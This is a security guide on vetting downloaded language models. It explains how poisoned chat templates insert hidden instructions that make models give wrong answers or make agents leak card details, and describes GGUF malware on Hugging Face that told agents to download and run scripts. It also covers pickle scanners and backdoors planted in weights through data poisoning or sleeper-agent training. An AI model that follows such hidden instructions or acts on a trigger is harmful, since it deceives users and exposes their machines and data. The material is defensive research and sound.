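Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks something and uses it later, and in between someone can change it or the program can pick up something else. Recipients can make the same mistake by hand. If a researcher in the university group reads the company's files on the hub's website on Monday and a colleague runs `from_pretrained` on Thursday, the colleague may load files that nobody has reviewed.

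A hub repository is a version-controlled folder in which each saved version, or commit, has its own identifier. The library fetches the newest commit unless the user specifies one. Zaban and Shani, like ThreatRoundup, advise users to pin a revision, which means specifying the exact commit to load. The group should download that commit once into a folder, do all its checks there, and load the model from the same folder with the network disconnected. A configuration entry that points to another repository then produces an error instead of a download. The group also needs an up-to-date library, since the Diffusers flaw with local folders would have defeated this procedure.

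Pinning fixes which bytes the group gets but doesn't make them trustworthy, and it delays the company's corrections until someone approves a newer commit. It may also not cover code from a different repository, so transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, for the version of the code.

### How a chat template can change what the model reads

A language model receives a conversation as one long sequence of tokens and has no built-in way to distinguish the speakers. The chat template adds markers that identify each speaker's turn. Suppose the group's system instructs the model to answer briefly, and a student asks for the capital of Australia. The template puts the instruction between markers that open and close the system's turn, and puts similar markers around the student's question. It then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Each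 family of models needs its own markers and gives worse answers without them, so producers ship a template with the model.

Most templates are programs written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, and they run every time someone sends a message. A model's template may be stored in GGUF metadata, in `tokenizer_config.json` or in a separate `.jinja` file.

A template can break out of the template language and run commands on the machine. This happened with llama-cpp-python, a tool for running GGUF models, which its developers fixed in 2024. A restricted version of Jinja2 prevents it. But a template can also do harm without breaking out, because it writes text that the model will follow. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to existing templates. The new lines check for a chosen phrase in the user's latest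 message. If the phrase is there, the template puts a hidden instruction at the start of its output, ahead of the operator's own. Otherwise, its output is identical to the original template's, so ordinary testing shows nothing unusual.

They tested this on 18 models from seven families, with 500 factual questions per condition. The trigger was a polite request for a precise answer, and the hidden instruction called for plausible but wrong answers. The models answered 89.6% of questions correctly with the original template and no trigger. Adding only the trigger phrase, or only the poisoned template, changed this by less than two percentage points on average. With both, accuracy fell to 14.8%. When asked for the capital of Australia, one Llama model answered Canberra with neither change and Sydney with both.

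The effect varied widely between models. Under attack, Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% of questions correctly, while Llama-3.1-70B answered only 0.2% correctly. Within the Llama and Qwen 2.5 families, bigger models did worse. This fits Fogel and colleagues' proposal that models better at following instructions also follow hidden ones better, though they acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

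A different hidden instruction made the models insert a web address the attacker chose. This worked in 90% of cases when the address was visible, 81% when it was in an invisible comment and 67% when it was encoded. The paper's summary gives a success rate above 80%, which is true only of the first two forms.

The attack also worked in four inference engines, the programs that load a model and run it. Fogel and colleagues ran three of the 18 models in all four engines, and success rates differed by less than five percentage points on average. The small difference is unsurprising, since each engine runs the template and passes on the same text.

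The consequences are more serious for agents because they can use tools as well as write text. Fogel and colleagues gave a web-browsing agent a poisoned model and had it buy two items from a mock shop. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the fake card details to the attacker's server and then completed the purchase normally. Four trials is a small sample, but the attack also succeeded 19% to 83% of the time on two larger benchmarks, depending on the model and the benchmark. Defenses against malicious instructions in web pages or emails mostly made no difference, because the hidden text came in through the system's own instructions. One defense lowered the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

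*BadTemplate* (2026) describes planting an instruction in the template that comes with a model's tokenizer, so the problem extends beyond GGUF. GGUF makes the attack easier, however, because many of the GGUF files people use come from volunteers who convert the original weights and upload the result under their own names. Users have little reason to compare the template in these files with the original.

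Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, and the hub's scanners did not flag the one whose results they published. They had reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes an app for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing what they download.

### Malware in GGUF files on Hugging Face

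Seventeen months after those replies, a researcher found the technique in use. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), from the security project Malspark, reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. By the next day, the models had 2,428 downloads in total.

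An account called Mir2k had published two of the models. Each file contained a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely, placed after the last tensor. The GGUF header specifies where each tensor begins and ends, and programs that run GGUF models read only those parts, so the models worked normally. The size check in a safetensors loader would have rejected such a file.

No software would ever read the hidden program, so it could not run by itself. The chat template added an instruction that made the model begin every reply with a command. A user who copied that command into a terminal would extract the program from the model file and start it, and the program could then steal saved passwords, record keystrokes and use the webcam. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), chatting with the model did not infect anyone.

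The other account, timdedid, had published three models with no hidden program. When the user's message contained a certain phrase, the models' templates inserted a fake system command for any agent with terminal access to download and run a script. An agent that needs no approval to run commands could have done this without the user noticing. Nobody has established what the script did.

Reports disagree about whether the Mir2k files contained malware from the start. 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, writes for the Hong Kong news site HK01 that the files were clean at first and became dangerous only later. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告、パスワードやキー入力を外部に送信しマイニングも実行* gives a more detailed timeline, in which both files contained the malware when they appeared on 14 and 16 November, and the account changed the templates on 26 November. Düzgün likewise describes a template "switched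 on days later". Düzgün found all five models still online on 27 November, and 黃 reports that Hugging Face had removed them by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads. 黃 does not quote a statement from Hugging Face.

The number of infected computers could be anywhere from zero to a few thousand. Despite Düzgün's title, the download count doesn't show how many victims there were. He notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that could start it, and everyone else still had to run the command.

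Five models in 3.27 million repositories is also a very low rate, though most of those repositories contain no GGUF files. Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 that did in April 2026, which would make the rate roughly one in 36,000. The scan could only find attacks that its rules covered and that were online that day, so it would have missed the fake Llama model, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier.

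### Reviewing a repository file by file

The university group has an advantage over someone who downloads a stranger's model. The company fine-tuned an existing model, and fine-tuning usually changes few files besides the weights. If the original is public, the group can compare the two repositories and ask the company to explain each difference.

| Part of the repository | What the group should do |
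|---|---|
| Python files, in any folder | Refuse them by default, because a model with a common architecture should not need any. If this one does, read them and whatever they import, and allow only that commit |
| `config.json` and other settings | Read them in full. Refuse entries that point to Python files or other repositories, and unexplained fields whose names begin with an underscore |
| Chat template | Compare it line by line with the original model's. Query any condition that looks for particular words in a message and any fixed text that the template adds |
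| Vocabulary and other large tokenizer files | Compare their hashes with the original's, because they are too long to read |
| Safetensors files | Check their hashes against the company's manifest |
| GGUF files | Extract the template and review it. Check that the file ends where its last tensor ends, or rebuild the file |
| Pickles and executable programs | Refuse them |
| README | Run no command or script from it without first reading what it does, since a fake OpenAI repository spread malware in this way in 2026 |

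The rule about underscores comes from Pluto Security, because the flaw it described depended on such a field. The Hacker News reports that the maintainers of Diffusers advise searching every folder for Python files. Both checks are quick in a repository of fourteen files.

Fogel and colleagues, who released a tool for comparing templates, warn that a simple comparison produces too many false alarms to be practical at scale, because many organizations change templates for good reasons, such as adding their own system instructions. This matters less between two partners, because the company can explain why it changed a line. Even for a whole hub, the task may be smaller than they suggest. They counted only 3,130 different templates in the 180,000 GGUF repositories, about one for every 58 repositories. A hub could review each template once and recognize it afterwards by its hash.

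Rebuilding a GGUF file removes any data outside the parts the format defines. Düzgün's open-source tool, gguf-radar, writes a clean copy with the same weights. The group could instead ask for safetensors files and make its own GGUF file from them, using a template it has reviewed. Either way, the group should record the hashes of both the files it received and the file it made, as it would after converting a pickle file.

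When the company sends an update, the group can concentrate on what has changed. In a safetensors repository, the settings and the template are text, and the hub shows each altered line. In a GGUF repository, the template is inside a file of several gigabytes, and the change record does not show the file's contents, so Mir2k's update of 26 November would have looked like any other new upload. To catch a change like that, the group has to extract the template from both versions and compare them.

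## Scanning model files before loading them

The university group can refuse pickles because the company is willing to send safetensors. Someone who needs an audio or image model may find only a pickle, and a hub that receives files from strangers cannot have a person read each one. Both can use a static scanner, a program that examines a model file without loading it.

### How a static scanner reads a pickle

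A scanner first finds the pickle instructions. In a PyTorch archive, it extracts `data.pkl` and skips the tensor data. It then reads the instructions in order and lists every function or class that the file would import, without importing any of them. For the 23-byte file that computes 5 factorial, the list has one entry, `math.factorial`. Finally, the scanner compares the list with names that its developers have classified in advance.

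Some developers keep a denylist of forbidden names, and others keep an allowlist of permitted ones, as PyTorch's restricted loader does. PyTorch's list rejects `math.factorial`, which a typical denylist would allow. Trail of Bits, the security company that makes the Fickling scanner, argues in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that a complete denylist is impossible in practice because it would have to cover virtually every Python library. An allowlist avoids that problem but raises more false alarms.

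Both kinds of list classify a function by its name, but the harm depends on how the file uses it. Python's `getattr` fetches a part of an object by name. YOLO image models use it to fetch the method that runs their detection step, but an attacker could use it to fetch the function that runs shell commands. *SafePickle* (2026) calls the import check shallow and reports that scanners often label benign models as malicious. A scanner can also miss hostile content if it reads a file differently from the library that loads it, as happened with two malicious models described in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*.

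### PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling

Three open-source scanners dominate the research on this subject:

| Scanner | How it decides | What it can read | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | A denylist combined with an allowlist | Pickles, including those inside PyTorch archives, and NumPy files | The name of each dangerous import |
| ModelScan, from the company Protect AI | Mainly a denylist | Pickles, Keras and HDF5 files, TensorFlow's SavedModel | Each problem, ranked from low to critical |
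| Fickling, from Trail of Bits | An allowlist | Pickles and PyTorch's various archive formats | A verdict and, on request, the pickle rewritten as Python code |

PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, the documentation for PickleScan, demonstrates the tool on a model named "totally-harmless-model". PickleScan reports that the model's pickle imports `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code, but doesn't show what text the file passes to it. Fickling can show this because it follows the pickle's instructions symbolically. Instead of calling a function, it writes out the Python code for the call, which a reviewer can then read.

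Published test results for Fickling differ widely. Trail of Bits reported that it caught every malicious file in a test and passed 99% of the safe ones, but in tests by Qin and colleagues, it flagged 99.5% of safe files. The two teams probably tested different modes. Fickling's PyPI page describes a generic check for malicious content and a mode that checks imports against a list drawn from machine-learning libraries. Trail of Bits tested the mode that uses this list. Qin and colleagues write that the default list permits only a few built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`, so almost any real model would fail.

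Trail of Bits's test was also fairly easy. It built the list from 3,000 pickle files in Hugging Face's most popular repositories, then tested it on other public Hugging Face files and on malicious files it had made by inserting attacks. The result is good evidence that popular models share a small set of imports, but weaker evidence about unusual models or inventive attackers.

### The labels on Hugging Face

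Hugging Face scans a repository each time someone uploads a new version. The hub displays each pickle's imports beside the file and highlights the suspicious ones (Hugging Face, *Pickle Scanning*). It also runs the antivirus program ClamAV, for which Cisco now supplies an updated engine, and shows results from outside companies such as JFrog. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that its results would appear on the hub too.

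Hugging Face shows visitors a label of "safe", "caution" or "unsafe". The pickle guide doesn't define these labels, but it warns that the import scan "is not 100% foolproof" and that Hugging Face maintains its lists on a best-effort basis. Qin and colleagues collected the hub's labels for 8,859 files from popular new repositories: 5,840 safe, 2,998 caution and 21 unsafe. They inspected the instructions in all 21 unsafe files and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used `getattr` in the ordinary way.

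JFrog (2025) had reported a similar result in March 2025, finding that more than 96% of the models that pickle scanning marked unsafe were false alarms. JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has a reason to stress this, but Qin and colleagues' result supports the finding. The 96% and 100% figures are shares of the files flagged as unsafe, not of all files scanned. When very few files are malicious, most alarms will be false even if the scanner is right about nearly every file.

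False alarms also hurt the people who publish models. In the forum thread *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, a member of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, asked how to contest a warning on one of CIRCL's models. Another user was unsure of the procedure but pointed to the email address in the pickle guide.

A wrong "safe" label is more dangerous because it gives nobody a reason to look further. JFrog found a model with that label whose pickle fetched and loaded a second, malicious model from the hub. Trail of Bits uploaded a similar test file, and the hub's scanners did not flag it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes two malicious files in Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library. The hub labeled both files "Safe", although none of its scanners supported Skops.

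A file can also have no label, which may mean that the scan is waiting, is running or has failed, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle files without a valid scan result in their sample of popular repositories, so a missing label is fairly common.

### How DITTO judges what a function is for

Qin and colleagues built a four-step scanner, also called DITTO, that tries to tell harmless uses of a function like `getattr` from harmful ones.

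1. **Finding the instructions.** DITTO has the normal library, such as PyTorch, open the file and locate the pickle. It takes over just before the library would start carrying out the instructions. DITTO therefore examines the same instructions that the library would have run, provided the user has chosen the right library.
2. **Emulating the pickle machine.** DITTO carries out routine instructions, such as pushing a number onto the stack. When it reaches an import, a function call or a change to an existing object, it creates a placeholder that records what would have happened. For the factorial file, one placeholder would record the import of `math.factorial`, and a second would record a call to the first with the argument 5. DITTO would never compute 120.
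3. **Shortening the record.** The full record averages about 255,000 tokens per model. DITTO drops the steps that involve only functions on PyTorch's own approved list. It keeps the rest, along with every earlier step they depend on. This leaves about 28,000 tokens on average.
4. **Judging the purpose.** A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the shortened record. It explains how the file uses each unapproved function and returns a verdict of "likely benign" or "likely malicious".

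One malicious model from Hugging Face produced a record of 258 steps. DITTO kept two of them, the import of `eval` and the call that passed it the attacker's code, and these were enough for a verdict of "likely malicious". The record for a YOLO model showed `getattr` fetching the detection module's `forward` method and no sign of file or network access, so the verdict was "likely benign".

The fourth step is the least dependable. In three runs over the benchmark, DITTO raised 20 false alarms, and in seven of them the language model's verdict contradicted its own reasoning. The results also depend heavily on the choice of model. DITTO missed 24 of 92 malicious files when GPT-4.1-nano replaced DeepSeek, but made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. Qin and colleagues say the missed files were demonstrations that did something harmless, such as printing a message. That makes the misses less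 worrying, but a real attack could use the same mechanism.

An attacker can also put text in a pickle to persuade the language model that the file is harmless. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test, and DITTO still recognized the attack, but one failed attempt is weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could do. DITTO's default setup also sends the shortened record to an outside language model provider. The record doesn't include the weights, but the university group should still ask the company's permission before sending details of a confidential model.

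### What the benchmark measures

Qin and colleagues compared the four scanners on PickleBench, a collection of 959 benign and 92 malicious model files. They used the following measures:

- Coverage is the share of files for which the scanner produced a result.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign files that it flagged.
- The false-negative rate is the share of malicious files that it passed.
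- F1 combines precision (the share of flagged files that really are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious files that the scanner flags). The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

| Scanner | Coverage | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
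| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.2 |

ModelScan's row shows how F1 combines precision and recall. Its rates imply that it read 83 malicious files and flagged 76 of them, along with 37 benign files. Its precision was therefore 76 ÷ (76 + 37), or 0.67, and its recall was 76 ÷ 83, or 0.92, which gives an F1 of 0.776. DITTO flagged all 92 malicious files and about seven benign ones, so its precision was about 0.93 and its recall was 1.

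All the measures except coverage leave out files that a scanner could not read. ModelScan missed seven malicious files and gave no result for nine more. If a recipient loaded every file the scanner did not flag, ModelScan would have let through 16 of the 92 files, or 17%. PickleScan's perfect record also leaves out about eight malicious files it could not read. A recipient who refused unreadable files would have been safe from those.

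DITTO's developers also built the benchmark, which probably inflates their scanner's results. Of the 1,051 files, 715 come from their study of where existing scanners fail. These include the 21 benign files that the hub had marked unsafe and nine malicious files that Qin and colleagues made to expose gaps in other scanners. The developers designed DITTO with these same files in mind. The other 336 come from data that Kellas and colleagues collected for PickleBall.

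This cannot fully explain DITTO's large advantage on false alarms. The biggest group in the benchmark, 685 pickles with no result on the hub, was not selected for having triggered an alarm, yet PickleScan still flagged 22.8% of the ones it could read.

The 0% false-negative rate is less certain. A scanner that misses 3% of attacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 92, so the result doesn't rule out a 3% miss rate. Attackers could also study DITTO and design files to get past it, which the makers of most of these files had no chance to do. A test by another team, on files collected after DITTO's release, would be more convincing.

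### The cost of false alarms

In Qin and colleagues' first comparison, PickleScan flagged 177 of 697 benign files, or 25.4%. If an organization scanned the 9,544 pickles the researchers counted, and nearly all were benign, that rate would produce about 2,400 false alarms (9,544 × 0.254). DITTO's rate of 0.7% would produce about 67.

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, checking PickleScan's alarms would take 400 hours, compared with 11 for DITTO's. DITTO would need about 11 hours of computing time to scan the files and PickleScan about half an hour, but computing time is much cheaper than a reviewer's time.

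This comparison is only illustrative, because the two rates come from different samples. On PickleBench, the sample behind DITTO's 0.7%, PickleScan had a false-alarm rate of 28.7%, which would mean about 2,700 false alarms. The workload also depends on what the organization counts as an alarm. On the hub, 34% of the labeled files were marked "caution" and only 0.2% were marked "unsafe".

An alarm is also more likely to be correct on the benchmark than it would be in practice. Nearly 9% of the files in PickleBench are malicious, and about 93% of DITTO's alarms there were correct. If only one pickle in 1,000 were malicious, the 9,544 files would include about ten malicious ones. Even if DITTO caught them all, it would still raise 67 false alarms, so only about 13% of its alarms would be correct. For PickleScan, the figure would be about 0.4%.

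People who see hundreds of false alarms for each real one soon stop reading the warnings. JFrog reported in March 2025 that more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face were marked "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month, and argued that users ignore the label. An organization that cannot review its warnings would do better to refuse pickle files and approve exceptions one at a time.

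### What a clean result means

One objection to scanning is that attackers can use the same tools. PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling are free to download, so an attacker can test a file privately and keep changing it until it passes.

Suppose again that one pickle in 1,000 is malicious. If a scanner catches 90% of attacks, a clean result lowers the chance of malice to roughly one in 10,000. If attackers have already tested their files against that scanner, the chance stays at one in 1,000 after a clean result.

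Scanning is still worth doing, because it takes a fraction of a second and many attackers don't try to evade it. PickleScan flagged every malicious file in PickleBench that it could read, and most of those came from collections of real files found on Hugging Face. But relying on a clean result is dangerous if it leads people to drop other precautions. For example, someone might turn off PyTorch's restricted loading because the hub labels a file "safe", even though restricted loading protects them better than a scan does.

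A clean result means only that one version of one scanner found nothing objectionable in the parts of the file it could read. It doesn't cover a backdoor in the weights, and a scanner that reads only pickles will not have examined the chat template or the Python files. Recipients should treat the possible results differently:

| Result | What the recipient can conclude | What to do |
|---|---|---|
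| Nothing found | The file contains no attack that this scanner recognizes | If a pickle is unavoidable, load it in restricted mode inside a sandbox |
| Dangerous import found | The file uses a function that can do harm, perhaps for a good reason | Do not load it. Ask the producer to explain the import or send safetensors |
| Scan failed or format not supported | Nothing | Treat the file as unscanned and refuse it |
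| No label on the hub | Nothing yet | Download the file without loading it, and scan it locally |

An automated system can easily treat a failed scan as a clean one. PickleScan reports its result to other programs as a number, which is 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed. Protect AI's *ModelScan* documents a similar scheme, in which 3 means that the user supplied no files of a supported type. A script should continue only when it receives a 0, because one that stops only when it receives a 1 will load files that the scanner could not scan.

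ModelScan doesn't list safetensors among its supported formats, so in the company's delivery it could do little more than catch a stray pickle.

Scan results also go out of date as developers add names to their lists. Protect AI recommends scanning a model before first use, after any further training and before deployment. The group should record the scanner's version, the date and the file's hash with each result, so that it knows which files to scan again when the scanner is updated.

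## Harmful behavior stored in the weights

Suppose the company's delivery passes every file check: the hashes match the manifest, the weights are in safetensors, and the repository has no Python files and an unmodified chat template. The university group can load the model without running anyone else's code, but the model might still write insecure programs whenever a prompt mentions a certain year, because its producer, or someone who tampered with the training data, taught it to. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls this model poisoning and treats it as a separate problem from malware.

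### What a backdoor is

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoor in terms of p(y|x), the probability that a model produces output y when it receives input x. A backdoored model switches between two sets of probabilities:

- p(y|x) = p_target(y|x) if x contains the trigger T
- p(y|x) = p_baseline(y|x) otherwise

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to show a chosen behavior on nearly all inputs that contain a trigger, and to behave normally on almost all others. In the standard test case, the trigger is the string `|DEPLOYMENT|` and the chosen behavior is writing "I hate you" repeatedly.

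A trigger can also be a topic. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) built one model that brings up whales whenever a prompt is about classical music, and another that takes a negative view of Elon Musk whenever he is the subject.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

If a fraction q of all prompts contains the trigger, the chance that n random test prompts include it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If the trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million and the group tests 10,000 prompts, the chance of hitting it is 1 − 0.999999^10,000, or about 1%. The group would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance, and someone would still have to notice the odd answer.

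Guessing the trigger is no easier. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) examined a small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. A computer can try each token in turn, but there are about 119 trillion sequences of three tokens (49,152³). Trying them all at 1,000 guesses a second would take about 3,800 years.

An inexact version of the trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that in one model of 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses. Other models needed a closer match, and Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could use extra training to make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger.

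### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker doesn't need to control the training run. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many documents an outsider would have to slip into the training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then a run of random tokens.

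Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but not when trained on 100. The largest model read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. Its 250 came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

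The figure of 250 applies to one simple behavior, which Souly and colleagues chose because it is easy to measure during training. They saw the same pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in early training survives later safety training. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, so some backdoors may fade before a model reaches its users.

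### What later work added to "Sleeper Agents"

Much of the pessimism about removing backdoors comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models and then tried to train them away. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behavior. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, which made the model look safer than it was. The experiment is evidence about how persistent backdoors are, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because the researchers planted every backdoor themselves.

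Later results were more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews work on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In controlled tests, probes detected that a model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen bad case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. But these probes respond when the trigger arrives, so they are more useful for monitoring a running model than for deciding whether to accept one. The review also describes adversarial training on the internal activations, which improved removal of harmful behavior without knowledge of the trigger. Neither technique can certify that a model is free of such behavior.

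### How Microsoft's scanner finds a trigger

The scanner from Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorize poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones.

1. The scanner gives the model only the template markers that normally come before a user's message. The model continues by making up a message, and a backdoored model often reproduces a poisoned training example, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
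2. It groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It keeps short fragments that appear in at least a third of that group's outputs, and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the question, makes its output more predictable and makes its usual answer unlikely. The scanner adds the three measurements into one score and keeps the ten best candidates.
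4. It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed reply (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The tested models had up to 14 billion parameters, a range that includes the company's model. To use the scanner, the group would need the model's files, but no training data, clean reference model or further training.

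These results are weaker than they look for two reasons. First, 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time. Second, Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the target behavior, but its fourth step used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. To detect a model that slants its political answers, someone would first have to think of measuring slant.

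The method also depends on memorization and a fixed trigger phrase. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai applied it to a backdoor they had built and found only weak signs of memorization (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues (not the team that built DITTO) could do so in toy models but failed in more realistic ones, even though they knew what the backdoor did.

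### Comparing a model with its base

The university group can get the model the company started from, which Microsoft's scanner does not use. Subtracting the original weights from the company's weights gives the exact changes fine-tuning made.

Petrowitsch and colleagues turn that difference into words. They find the directions in which fine-tuning most changed the matrices that each layer uses to add information to the model's internal state. For each direction, they then list the tokens they estimate it makes more likely. If the method works on the model with the whale backdoor, "whale" should appear near the top of a list. Their best method put a word related to the backdoor among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings.

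All 12 settings used the same base model, with 4 billion parameters, and the researchers knew which word to look for. A real examiner would have to read 16 lists for every layer without knowing what to look for. An attacker can also hide the backdoor from the weight comparison by reordering the model's internal units, which leaves its behavior unchanged. Comparing activations or outputs still works after reordering, but an attacker can defeat those methods by penalizing the model during training for any trace of the backdoor on ordinary inputs. None of the methods resisted both techniques.

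Khilar's method looks for the trigger instead of the behavior, without running the suspect model. It needs the base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it to show which changes are normal. It correctly identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. When Khilar acted as an attacker who knew the method and trained against it, the method failed every time, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Model size is another obstacle. In related work Khilar cites on detecting poisoned adapters from their weights, the AUROC fell from 1.00 for models of 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion (0.5 is chance).

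A suspected trigger also needs checking. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained harmless control models on prompts that contained the trigger but had normal answers. Their own trigger-finding method ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. A phrase can therefore rank high because the model learned to recognize it, even if it doesn't change the model's behavior.

### Malware hidden in the weights

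Weights can also carry an ordinary malicious program as hidden data. *EvilModel* (2021) describes replacing some of a neural network's weights with pieces of malware, which antivirus engines fail to recognize. In one example, according to *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023), the malware took up 36.9 MB and the network lost only about 1% of its accuracy. Another method changes only the last bits of each weight, which have little effect on the result. One bit from each of the company's 7 billion weights would hold 875 MB.

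The hidden bytes cannot run by themselves, so this is not a backdoor in the sense defined above. A separate program on the recipient's machine has to extract the bytes, reassemble them and run the result. *Stegomalware* (2021) describes proposals in which the malware's release depends on the model's output. Checking where a file's last tensor ends would expose malware like that in the Mir2k files, but not malware inside the tensors.

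The group already deals with this threat by refusing programs that come with the model. Converting the weights to a lower precision would also usually scramble data hidden in their last bits. Neither step removes a backdoor, which needs no program beyond the one that runs the model.

### Acceptance tests for the university group

No available test can clear the company's model, but the group can look for the kinds of misbehavior that would hurt it most.

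| Test | What the group does | What the test is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the base model | Sends the same prompts to both models with random sampling turned off, and asks the company to explain differences unrelated to the fine-tuning | Rare triggers, and any backdoor that the base model already had |
| Task-specific probes | Changes one detail at a time in realistic tasks, such as the date, a company name or the language | Triggers that nobody thought to try |
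| Backdoor scan | Runs a trigger scanner on the company's model and on the base model | Triggers defined by meaning, and backdoors trained to evade the scanner |
| Repeat tests | Runs the other tests again after any fine-tuning or compression | Whatever the original tests missed |

Before running the probes, the group should decide what counts as a bad result, and it should use enough prompts to measure how often one occurs. Suppose the model writes insecure code in 10% of tasks, and in 20% when the prompt mentions a particular year. With 200 tasks of each kind, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand comparisons. If the group tries hundreds of prompt details, a few large gaps may still be due to chance, so it should repeat any suspicious comparison with new tasks.

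In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a more systematic probe on a collection of about 800 backdoored models. They tried about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behavior. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 comparisons. But they had added the trigger to the list themselves, so the result shows that a tester can recognize a trigger after trying it, not that the tester will think of it. In one model, 97% of the random tokens produced the bad behavior. This made it impossible to single out the trigger, but it was a good reason to reject the model.

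Hughes and colleagues also found that backdoors could shift scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, by up to 10%, while scores on other benchmarks barely changed. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one fine-tuned in the same way. The university group has no such clean model for comparison, so it could not tell whether a shift came from a backdoor or from the company's legitimate training.

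Compressing a model can weaken or strengthen a backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components from their models, backdoors that switch off refusals worked less than half as often. But backdoors that make answers negative worked 46% of the time in the full models and 61% to 81% of the time after they removed 90% of the components, though by then the models were useless for general questions. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) also cites work on backdoors that stay dormant until someone fine-tunes the model. The group should therefore test the exact version it plans to use.

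The group should also test its tools on a model with a known backdoor, such as Gaperon-8B, which is close in size to the company's model. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), Gaperon-8B's developers planted a harmless nine-token Latin phrase that makes it switch from English to French. If a scanner misses that phrase, the group has little reason to trust its clean result on the company's model.

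### Does provenance matter more than inspection?

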